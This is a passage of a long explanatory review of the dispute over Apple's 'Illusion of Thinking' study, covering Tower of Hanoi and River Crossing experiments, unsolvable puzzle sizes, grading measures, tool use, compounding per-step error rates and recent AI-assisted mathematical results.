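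Neither of them tested whether shorter working causes the wrong answers. One test would be to train a model that gives up at nine or ten disks to write out the working for every move, and see whether its accuracy rises. If it did, the shortening would be a cause of failure. But the model could also be writing less because it had already lost track of the solution. The Apple data fit both accounts, since the fall in tokens begins close to the point where accuracy collapses. Training is therefore a good explanation for why the working gets shorter, but a more speculative one for why the answers are wrong.

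### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because their answers are too long, splitting the work into shorter answers should help. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, first released in July 2025. They split each puzzle into separate requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. Each request asked for a fixed number of moves from the current position, and the next request continued from wherever those moves ended. They tested every size from three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each.

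Even when the task was split up and no single answer was long, Gemini's success rate dropped as the number of disks grew, and from about eight disks it failed consistently. The researchers conclude that the output limit does not fully explain the failures, and that the models also have trouble with the puzzle itself.

The average number of tokens per request followed the familiar curve, rising with the number of disks while Gemini could still solve the puzzle and then falling. The average is a better measure than the total, because a run that fails at the first request uses few tokens in total whatever the size of the puzzle. Every request asked for the same number of moves, so the fall counts against the idea that models use fewer tokens because the requested answer is long. Gemini could still have reacted to the height of the tower, which each request described.

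The experiment made only ten attempts at each puzzle size, and a model that solved a quarter of its puzzles would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call for more attempts and more models. They also compared Gemini's results with curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 that they estimated by eye from the Apple group's plots. They give no results for Gemini solving the same puzzles in one response, so the splitting might have helped Gemini somewhat, or even hurt it.

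Short requests require less writing, but they might have hurt performance by adding some planning. A solver who works through the puzzle in one go can alternate between moving disk 1 and making the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. A solver who starts from a half-finished position, with no record of the last move, doesn't know which of the two comes next. Take the three-disk puzzle after two moves, with disk 3 on peg A, disk 2 on B and disk 1 on C. To find the next move from the position alone, the solver has to reason down from the largest disk. Disk 3 must get to C, so the two smaller disks must gather on B. Disk 2 is already there, so disk 1 has to move to B. With eight disks, this reasoning can take eight steps, and the solver has to repeat it at the start of every request.

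The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. Each received the other's latest moves, worked out the current position from them, and proposed the next few. This did much worse, with problems starting at only four disks. In most attempts the pair made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal and kept using large numbers of tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the pair kept going because the models treated the puzzle as solvable. A simpler possibility is that neither model could reliably track its place in the solution. That would not have forced them into illegal moves, since every position allows at least one legal move.

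Su and colleagues found the same circling when they asked for only one move at a time. Their models made each move by calling a small program that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models didn't have to track the disks themselves, and they could see the full history of the game. Accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once. With eight disks, when a model came back to an earlier position, there was about a 40% chance that it repeated a continuation it had already tried.

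Su and colleagues think writing the whole solution at once may have been easier because the models could reproduce a sequence they had seen in training. This explanation is plausible, but this part of their experiment is weak evidence about reasoning models because it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, apparently without extended reasoning.

In the ten-disk variant in *A model of errors in transformers*, accuracy fell as the prompt asked for more moves, and the decline fitted a build-up of small random errors. This counts against the idea that a tall tower alone makes models fail, since they would then do badly even when asked for only the first few moves. The experiments by Dellibarda Varela and Su don't show that short requests are useless. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also asks for one move at a time, but takes a vote among several answers before making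 each move, and it completed a far longer run than any of these experiments.

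## Were some of the puzzles impossible, or marked unfairly?

Opus and Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the first version of the Apple study had no solution, which a short proof confirms. They also objected that a model got the same zero for a wrong move, an unfinished list of moves or a refusal. Whether that marking was unfair depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

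### Which River Crossing puzzles have a solution

In River Crossing, everyone starts on the left bank, and the boat cannot cross empty. The safety rule applies on land and in the boat: no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is about 1,200 years old. According to Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, it first appeared around the year 800 in a collection by Alcuin, with three married couples in place of the actors and agents. Efimova also gives the size of boat that each number of pairs needs:

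| Boat holds | Most pairs it can serve |
|---:|:---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | any number |

Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger ones. Puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the first version of the study scored every attempt at them as a failure.

The limits follow from the safety rule. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor shares a bank with at least one agent, so every actor's own agent must be there too. As long as the agents stay divided between the banks, the boat can carry only complete pairs.

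A boat for two or three has room for just one complete pair. One pair goes over, one pair has to bring the boat back, and nobody has gained anything, as Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) observe in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*. With a boat for three, the best a solver can do is this:

1. Send three actors over first, then their three agents in one trip. There are now three complete pairs on the right.
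2. Send one pair back with the boat, which leaves two pairs on the right.
3. Take all the agents who are still on the left across in a single trip. The boat holds three, so there can be at most three of them.

Two pairs on the right and three on the left make five. With a sixth pair, an agent would be left behind at step 3, and the solver would again be swapping one pair for another. For a boat that holds two, the same count gives three pairs, with one on the right and two on the left. A boat that holds four removes the limit, because it can take two pairs over and bring one back. Spahn and Zeilberger show that this routine moves $n$ pairs in $2n-3$ crossings, which is 197 for 100 pairs.

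Efimova's own proof lists the positions that a solver can reach. It uses missionaries and cannibals, a simpler version of the puzzle in which nobody is paired and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries in a group that includes both. Any solution for actors and agents also works for this version, so if this version is impossible, the original is too. With four of each and a boat for two, the rules permit 26 positions, but a solver can reach only 11 of them from the start, and the finish is not one of them. For six of each and a boat for three, Efimova's formula gives 17 reachable positions, few enough to check by hand.

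A model could therefore have worked out that the larger puzzles were impossible. Opus and Lawsen write that the models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quote no output in which a model did so. A model that did would have received no credit, since only a list of moves that reached the goal counted as a success.

### The puzzle with three pairs

In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues explain that they dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs because these need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They do not say outright that the puzzles had no solution. Their main defence is that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a size that a boat for two can serve. Here is a solution in 11 crossings, the fewest possible, with a1 for the first actor and A1 for that actor's agent:

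| Crossing | In the boat | Direction | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---:|:---|:---:|:---|:---|
| 1 | a1 a2 | over | a3 A1 A2 A3 | a1 a2 |
| 2 | a1 | back | a1 a3 A1 A2 A3 | a2 |
| 3 | a1 a3 | over | A1 A2 A3 | a1 a2 a3 |
| 4 | a1 | back | a1 A1 A2 A3 | a2 a3 |
| 5 | A2 A3 | over | a1 A1 | a2 a3 A2 A3 |
| 6 | a2 A2 | back | a1 a2 A1 A2 | a3 A3 |
| 7 | A1 A2 | over | a1 a2 | a3 A1 A2 A3 |
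| 8 | a3 | back | a1 a2 a3 | A1 A2 A3 |
| 9 | a1 a2 | over | a3 | a1 a2 A1 A2 A3 |
| 10 | a1 | back | a1 a3 | a2 A1 A2 A3 |
| 11 | a1 a3 | over | – | everyone |

The sixth crossing is awkward because two of the four people who have got across have to go back. A solver who always tries to increase the number of people on the right will not find this move. Spahn and Zeilberger find just four shortest solutions to the missionaries version, and these differ only in the positions after the first and tenth crossings.

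The models in the Apple study often failed before the sixth crossing, with first errors as early as the fourth. In its failed attempt at two pairs, Claude misjudged who was allowed to be with whom, which suggests that applying the safety rule was part of the trouble. These are real failures on solvable puzzles. The impossible sizes added zeros after accuracy had already dropped close to zero, so removing them does not move the point of collapse.

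The Apple group's suggestion that such puzzles were rare in the training data is hard to believe for the three-pair puzzle, at least under its older names. It is the classic version, and Efimova notes that researchers have used it and the missionaries puzzle to illustrate artificial intelligence methods since the early 1960s. But remembering the missionaries solution would not have been quite enough. At the sixth crossing of that solution, any missionary can go back with any cannibal. In the actors and agents version, the actor and agent who go back must be a pair, so the solver has to keep track of individuals as well as numbers.

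### Gemini on solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the River Crossing experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused the Apple prompts with small changes. They tested boats with two to four places and between two and 100 pairs, making ten attempts at each combination. Gemini had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-place or four-place boat, including the one with 100 pairs. It did worst and used the most tokens on the puzzles with four and five pairs and a three-place boat.

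Gemini could therefore solve the three-pair puzzle on which the models the Apple group tested had collapsed. Failing at 11 crossings was a weakness of those models, not a limit on reasoning models in general.

Length does not explain Gemini's results either. With five pairs and a boat for three, the method in the proof above takes 11 crossings when carried through to the end, and no shorter solution exists. The table compares three of the puzzles, with the number of shortest solutions taken from Spahn and Zeilberger's work on the missionaries version:

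| Pairs | Boat holds | Fewest crossings | Shortest solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | reliable |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 25 | weakest |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | 361 | reliable |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the five-pair puzzle is hard because it has very few solutions and lies on the boundary between two kinds of puzzle. The 100-pair puzzle supports this explanation because it is longer but has many more shortest solutions, and a solver who strays from one can easily recover. But Gemini solved the three-pair puzzle without difficulty, even though it has the fewest solutions of all. That puzzle also lies on a boundary, since three pairs is the most that a two-person boat can get across. Gemini's familiarity with the puzzle may explain this exception. The number of solutions still predicts Gemini's results better than length does, but it can't be the only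 factor.

They also make a mistake about the boundary. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three are easier because they have a wider range of solutions. These puzzles are impossible, as the solvability rule earlier in their paper shows.

They present the 100-pair result as evidence that models can solve highly complex tasks that would challenge even human solvers. But the puzzle takes little planning once the solver notices that two pairs can go over and one can come back. After that, it needs to remember little more than which pairs have crossed. Making 197 crossings in a row without a mistake is still a good result as execution. The same model failed consistently at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. The two solutions are of similar length, but in the Tower of Hanoi the solver has to choose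 among disks whose arrangement keeps changing.

### Instructions that did not match the marking

Opus and Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World, the puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the checker accepted any valid sequence that reached the goal. Opus and Lawsen cite a 2001 paper by John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux, which showed that a program can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks. But finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. A model that followed the instruction might have used up its effort shortening a solution that would already have passed.

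Claude's repetitive working on the two-disk Tower of Hanoi hints at this. Claude had already found the right answer when it wrote that it was "second-guessing" itself because the problem called for the minimum sequence. It then confirmed that three moves were the fewest possible and went through the solution again. But the Tower of Hanoi prompt printed in the study doesn't specify the minimum, so either that run used different wording or Claude misstated its instructions.

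Nobody seems to have run Blocks World both with and without the word "minimum", so we don't know how much difference the word made. With the word included, DeepSeek-R1, at the usual temperature, still solved 44.1% of the puzzles with four blocks, and its accuracy did not collapse until 30 blocks.

The handling of badly formatted answers is a smaller problem. The Apple group's software removed comments and converted moves to a standard format, and only then discarded answers it could not use. Discarding an answer, unlike marking it wrong, reduces the number of attempts that the score is based on. If R1's 18.2% at eight disks came from four successes in 22 usable answers, counting the other three as failures would have lowered it to 16%. That difference is small, but it would be much larger at sizes where a model often declined to write out the moves.

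### One attempt, several grades

The main complaint about the marking is that a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure, with no partial credit.

Suppose a model writes out all 255 moves for taking eight disks from peg A to peg C, and every move matches the correct solution except move 50. At that point disk 1 is on B, and disk 2 should go from A to C. The model instead moves disk 2 from A to B, which is illegal because disk 1 is smaller.

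A checker could stop at the illegal move, or it could skip that move, leave disk 2 where it is, and try the rest of the list. If it continues, some later moves also fail. For example, disk 3 cannot leave A at move 52 because disk 2 is still on top of it. In total, 18 moves are illegal. The six smallest disks finish on C as they should, but the two largest never leave A.

| Measure | Grade for this attempt |
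|:---|:---|
| Whole run correct | 0 |
| Position of first error | move 50 |
| Legal moves, if the checker stops at the error | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Legal moves, if the checker carries on | 237 of 255 (93%) |
| Moves that match the correct list | 254 of 255 (99.6%) |
| Positions that are correct after each move | 49 of 255 (19%) |

The last row uses a form of partial credit that *PRIME* (2026) defines for tasks with many steps:

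$$\text{PartialCredit} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\sigma_t = \sigma_t^*\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\sigma_t$ is the model's position after step $t$, and $\sigma_t^*$ is the correct position. The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. In the example, at least one disk is in the wrong place after every move from the 50th onwards, so only the first 49 positions earn credit.

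All these grades are accurate, and they range from 0 to 99.6%. The choice of measure can also change how steeply performance seems to fall as tasks get longer. In a different kind of task, reported in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), three models had to reproduce chains of one to three links. With all-or-nothing marking, the share of correct chains they recovered fell by an average of 34.4 percentage points between one link and three. When each correct link earned credit, the average drop was 13.6 points.

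### Which measure suits which question

All-or-nothing marking is right when a partly correct result is useless. In the example, 93% of the moves are legal, but the tower is still in two pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* defends this standard by citing safety-critical systems in which no error is tolerable. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on most tests but makes failure almost certain over thousands of steps. Utsho and colleagues also accept only solutions that are valid from start to finish.

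The Apple group could therefore fairly say that the models it tested could not reliably produce correct solutions to the larger puzzles. But the score alone does not show that the models could not reason about the puzzle, because a model that makes one slip in 255 moves gets the same zero as a model that has no method for solving it. Small error rates compound over many steps, so strict marking can make a modest weakness look like a total inability.

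Shojaee and colleagues usefully report the position of the first error, which gives some of the missing information. It is the natural measure of how far a model can get unaided, but it does not show what happens next. A first error at move 50 could be a single slip in an otherwise perfect list, as in the example, or the start of 200 moves of nonsense. The figures in the Apple study do not distinguish between these, but a researcher could do so by comparing the rest of each failed list with the correct one. The position of the first error also misses legal moves in the wrong direction, which the checker does not treat as errors.

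The share of legal moves helps show whether a model knows the rules, but it is a poor measure of progress, because a model could move disk 1 back and forth between two pegs 255 times and score 100%. Matching moves against the correct list avoids this problem but is too generous in the example, where it counts moves the model could not have made as right. It suits work with independent steps, such as filling in 255 separate forms, where a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. Comparing positions is stricter and suits dependent steps, but it assumes a single correct route. A model that took a legal detour and still solved the puzzle would lose marks, although the Apple checker would have passed it.

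Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) report several of these measures together, along with the kind of failure, in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, which uses the same four puzzles as the Apple study. They trained two families of models, far smaller than today's reasoning models, on puzzles of up to size seven and tested them on sizes eight to ten. They measured the success rate, the share of legal moves and, for solved puzzles, how much longer the solution was than the shortest possible one. They sorted failures into illegal moves, unreadable output, loops and stopping too early.

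In Blocks World, the versions of GPT-2 that Mannem and colleagues trained solved 21% to 25% of the smaller puzzles and none of the larger ones. On the smaller puzzles, 80% to 92% of the failures were loops of legal moves. On the larger ones, more than 91% were illegal moves. The models had learned which moves were legal at the sizes they trained on, but this did not carry over to larger puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the best models scored 1.11% on the smaller puzzles, but Mannem and colleagues found that every puzzle they solved had started in its goal position and required no moves.

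## If a model can write the program but not the moves, can it reason?

Writing out all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about five times the output limit in the Apple study, but a program that prints them needs only a few lines. Opus and Lawsen therefore asked models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution when called. They report very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens, and conclude that the models reason well when they don't have to write out every move.

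A correct answer can be as short as this:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, "A", "C", "B")
```

If you change the 15 to a 20, the same program prints more than a million moves. Its length doesn't depend on the number of disks, so adding disks no longer makes the task harder. This limits what the test can show, because accuracy could not collapse as the puzzle grew, whatever weaknesses the models had.

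The evidence is also thin. Opus and Lawsen give no success rates, and they concede that they could not afford enough trials for proper statistics. They say they tested the same models as the Apple study, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both. Still, nobody in the dispute doubts that models can write this program, though they disagree about what that shows.

### The "agentic gap"

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the Apple set-up forced models to write out the steps themselves when they would naturally have handed that work to a program. They call the resulting shortfall an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but had no means to act.

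They tested this on River Crossing rather than the Tower of Hanoi, using two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o:

| Model | Could run Python? | Puzzle | Result |
|:---|:---:|:---|:---|
| o4-mini | no | several, including 5 pairs with a boat for 3 | failed on all but trivial cases |
| GPT-4o | yes | 2 to 5 pairs | solved |
| o4-mini | yes | 2 to 5 pairs | solved |
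| GPT-4o | yes | 20 pairs with a boat for 4 | invalid solution |
| o4-mini | yes | 20 pairs with a boat for 4 | solved at the second attempt |

Without tools, o4-mini sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both models usually solved the smaller puzzles by breadth-first search, which tries every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. With five pairs, ten people and a boat can each be on either of two banks, so there are at most $2^{11}$, or 2,048, positions, which a computer can search almost instantly. With 20 pairs the maximum is $2^{41}$, about 2.2 trillion, so a solver needs a more efficient method. GPT-4o chose a plausible pattern, ran it and presented an invalid solution without detecting the error. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to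 a method that moves people in pairs.

These results come from a few shared ChatGPT conversations, so they show what the models could do but not how often they did it. They also fit less well than Khan and colleagues suggest with the theory that the models fail at execution and not at reasoning. A breadth-first search finds the solution as well as carrying it out, so a model that writes one never has to plan the crossings, and o4-mini's text-only failures may well have been failures of planning. With 20 pairs, both models had Python, but only one succeeded, because it checked its plan. Khan and colleagues accept that tools alone are not enough.

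### Apple's answer

Shojaee and colleagues responded to the argument about tools in the revised version of their study. They write that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so allowing tools would not show whether a model can understand a problem and work through it. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. Marcus had used the same comparison in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer Chinese messages, producing replies that look fluent without understanding any of them.

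The training data contains solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could have produced the Lua function from memory. A test with a newly invented puzzle would be much more informative.

The Chinese room is a poor fit, though, because it is as much an objection to the Apple group's own test as to the use of tools. Searle's person follows the rules perfectly and still understands nothing. If that is possible, a perfect list of 255 moves would not show understanding either. The computer that runs the Lua function produces such a list without understanding anything.

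The comparison with the student works better, up to a point. An exam contains a few integrals, each short enough for someone who knows the method to finish, and most examiners give marks for the method. A single calculation of 255 steps, with no marks after the first slip, would mainly test carefulness. A student who worked out an integration program from scratch, rather than copying one, would have shown a good deal of understanding. Shojaee and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that tools become valuable where the code is unknown and the solver has to develop it by reasoning.

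They also ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps on its own. This assumes that writing code depends on being able to carry out the steps.

### Writing a program and tracing it

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured the two skills separately. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and hard optimisation problems, and compared three ways of answering:

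| How the model answered | Correct |
|:---|---:|
| Reasoned in ordinary language, with no code | 17.21% |
| Wrote a program, then worked out by hand what it would return | 17.37% |
| Wrote the same program, and Python ran it | 48.84% |

The last two rows use identical programs, so they differ only in whether Python or the model executed them. In 33.08% of cases, running the program in Python produced the right answer but the model's trace of it produced a wrong one. The reverse happened in only 1.61%. When a program gave the right answer in Python, the model reached that answer by tracing only about a third of the time. Models can therefore write correct code that they cannot reliably trace, which extends the Tower of Hanoi result to a much wider range of problems.

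The size of the gap calls for some caution. The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were mostly small or fairly old. The programs could also use Python's scientific libraries, including one for optimisation. If a program passes a problem to a library in a single line, a model tracing the program has to do all of the library's work itself. Some of Python's advantage probably comes from such cases. More than half of the answers were wrong even when Python ran the code, so the models clearly had trouble writing suitable programs too.

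Models also have trouble tracing ordinary software. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a test in which models predict what real programs do when they run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.8% on a measure based on pairs of successive lines.

A correct program is good evidence that a model has understood the method if the problem is unfamiliar, because the program has to work for inputs the model has never seen, but it is weak evidence if the problem comes from a textbook. A model that fails to trace the program can't be trusted to carry out the steps, but it may still know why they work. Many programmers who can write a correct sorting routine would make a mistake if they used it to sort a thousand numbers on paper.

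This supports the view of Sinha and colleagues that the models fail at execution rather than reasoning. But the two are harder to separate than that view implies, because a long argument requires keeping track of which cases are finished and what each one established. A model that loses track of its disks at move 50 could also lose track of those cases, and then its reasoning would suffer.

### Would a person do any better?

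Critics of the Apple study pointed out that people make mistakes on long puzzles too. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus treats this as a real weakness in the study's argument and accepts that many people go wrong with eight disks. Lawrence Chan doubts that he could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error. Neither gives measurements, and the Apple study had no human participants, which Khan and colleagues criticise. A fair experiment would have to use pencil and paper, because someone with real disks can always see the current position, while the models had to keep track of it in their working.

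Even without that experiment, the comparison with people shows that a single slip in hundreds of moves does not prove that a solver cannot reason, since many people would slip too. Marcus replies that machines should do better than people, because we invented calculators and computers to do long calculations without error. He adds that people fail largely because their memory is limited, while a computer has gigabytes of it. It is reasonable to expect that reliability from a tool, but a solver can be unreliable and still reason.

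Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple study's two lead authors, told Marcus that the group based its argument on the models' written reasoning, which did not look logical to the researchers, and on the finding that giving the models the algorithm did not help. He said the argument was not that models have limits and people don't. The group's argument is better than counting errors, but it depends heavily on the algorithm experiment, and the models may simply have ignored the algorithm.

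### Does the collapse show that models cannot generalise?

Marcus draws a much broader conclusion. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks, which language models are built on, generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He sees the collapse as another example. In his view, a model that succeeds with four disks but fails with eight never had a general solution, though it appeared to.

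Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long questioned whether the text that reasoning models write should be called thinking. As Marcus describes his work, that text does not always match what the model does, and steps that look correct can end in a wrong answer. In a message that Marcus quotes, Kambhampati says that models learn to approximate how an algorithm unfolds over longer and longer runs, but do not reliably learn any single algorithm. He does not consider this "a complete deal killer" for using them.

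Kambhampati's version is more precise, and it would explain why better models get further before they fail. But a model that had learned the algorithm properly and made occasional mistakes would also get further as those mistakes became rarer, so the collapse alone is consistent with both descriptions.

Chan disagrees with Marcus but provides some of the best evidence for Marcus's side. Chan found that models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when it described actors and agents. Sometimes a model gave the correct answer even though its working did not lead to it. Both observations suggest that the models were remembering a solution.

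Chan nevertheless warns against drawing general conclusions from failures like these. Researchers have been announcing fundamental limits of neural networks for about 60 years. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but networks with more layers can compute it. Chan thinks a convincing claim of a fundamental limit needs a mathematical proof or a strong trend in the evidence, along with a reason to expect the limit to persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it. Chan also rejects the idea that a system either reasons or merely memorises, since people also rely on rules of thumb that have worked before.

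The history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether this particular limit will last. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders cannot know whether a model improved through a real advance or through training on the specific problem. It is just as hard for them to tell what lies outside its training data, which is a problem for his argument because they may be tempted to decide that after seeing where the model fails. A fair test needs a problem whose solution could not have been in the data, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics.

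### Results from 2026

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two classic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take time proportional to $n^2$ and $n^3$. After decades of attempts had produced only slight gains, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The saving has no practical use yet, but it disproves both hypotheses.

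Claude found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had given an internal research model some open problems in the theory of cryptography, one of which was to check and improve certain constructions. Claude instead developed an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind those constructions, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm. It builds on work from the early 1980s, but combining the pieces was not routine, as they had tried similar approaches without success.

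Other models have produced comparable results. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another hypothesis of this kind and credits the result almost entirely to AI. The result came out of a long chat with OpenAI's Astra model, and Claude Opus 5.5 then refined it, both with minimal human input. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in a single day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems.

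The Apple group had written that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". If that means systems built on language models cannot reason their way to something new, these results refute it. The new algorithm for 3SUM was not in any training data, because nobody had found one. Claude combined known ideas, as mathematicians also do. In their reply on tools, Shojaee and colleagues had set apart this kind of case, in which the solver has to develop unknown code by reasoning.

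In 2025 Marcus called models' success with code a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with the exact rules of conventional software. He could answer that computer-checked proofs are the same kind of win. But Anthropic checked the 3SUM proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing the paper. They do not say whether Claude could run ordinary code during its session, so software may still have helped with the discovery.

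Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed at eight disks in the Apple group's tests, and a later model's proof is not evidence that the later model could write out a thousand moves without a slip. One wrong move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution, whereas Claude's session, which was 250 times as long as the longest response the Apple group allowed, could have contained any number of false starts because only the final algorithm had to be right. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody would expect all of those tokens to be correct.

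Models can now also produce very long results in which every step is correct. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can try again, and later mistakes don't undo the intermediate results Lean has already accepted. The models in the Apple study had to find their own mistakes, and missing one made the whole list wrong.

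## Why can a small error rate look like a sudden collapse?

Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets $n$ moves right in a row is then

$$\text{whole-run accuracy} = p^n.$$

In the Apple study's ten-disk puzzles, the first error typically came at around move 100. If half of all runs are still correct after 100 moves, then $p^{100} = 0.5$, which makes $p$ about 0.9931, or one error in every 145 moves. A model with this error rate would do as follows:

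| Disks | Moves | Runs with no error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 65% |
| 7 | 127 | 41% |
| 8 | 255 | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.08% |

The error rate is the same in every row. Accuracy falls so fast because an extra disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice, with one move in between. The run is correct only if both halves and the middle move are correct, so if $a_N$ is the accuracy with $N$ disks,

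$$a_{N+1} = p\,a_N^2.$$

Squaring hardly changes a number close to 1 (99% becomes 98%), but it reduces 41% to 17% and 17% to 3%. Accuracy plotted against the number of disks therefore stays high for a while and then drops steeply. When plotted against the number of moves, the same figures form a smooth curve that falls fastest at the start and has no critical size.

Testing each size only 25 times makes the drop look even sharper, because a model that solves 2.9% of nine-disk puzzles will fail all 25 attempts about half the time.

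### Horizon length

You can also turn the formula round and ask how long a run the model can manage. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length $H_s$ as the number of steps at which whole-run accuracy falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99%, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. When the error rate $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is small, the 50% horizon is close to $0.69/\varepsilon$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. In the Tower of Hanoi, that is enough for one more disk. To solve half of all ten-disk puzzles, a model can average at most one error in about 1,500 moves. For 20 disks, the limit is one in 1.5 million.

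Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula for compounding errors, usually presented as bad news for language models, also means that small gains in step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising step accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about eight steps to the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error. Raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds nearly 350. Either improvement would barely change scores on a test made of short questions.

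A step can be a move or a token, as long as $p$ and $n$ use the same unit. Opus and Lawsen count tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a ten-disk solution, they calculate a success rate of just under 37% if each token is right 99.99% of the time, and below 0.005% if each is right 99.9% of the time. They use these figures to criticise the argument, which they think wrongly assumes that models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt.

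### Earlier versions of the argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the argument famous in March 2023 with slides for a debate at New York University, one of them headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models, which include all the models in this dispute, write one token at a time. If $e$ is the probability that any one token takes the answer off every correct path, and errors are independent, then an answer of $n$ tokens has a $(1-e)^n$ chance of being correct. LeCun argued that more training can lower $e$ but cannot make it zero, and long answers therefore need a different kind of model. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independent errors are a strong assumption.

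Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the argument more carefully in *Faith and Fate*. They had tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and found that the models usually got single steps right but not long chains of steps. One of their two propositions covers tasks that combine the results of many separate calculations. The other covers tasks that feed each result into the next calculation, as the Tower of Hanoi does, and allows for the possibility of recovering from an error by luck.

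Let $s_n$ be the chance that the result after $n$ steps is correct, $\varepsilon$ the chance of an error on a correct input, and $c$ the largest chance that a wrong input still leads to the right output. A correct result can come from a correct one, with no new error, or from a wrong one, by luck. So

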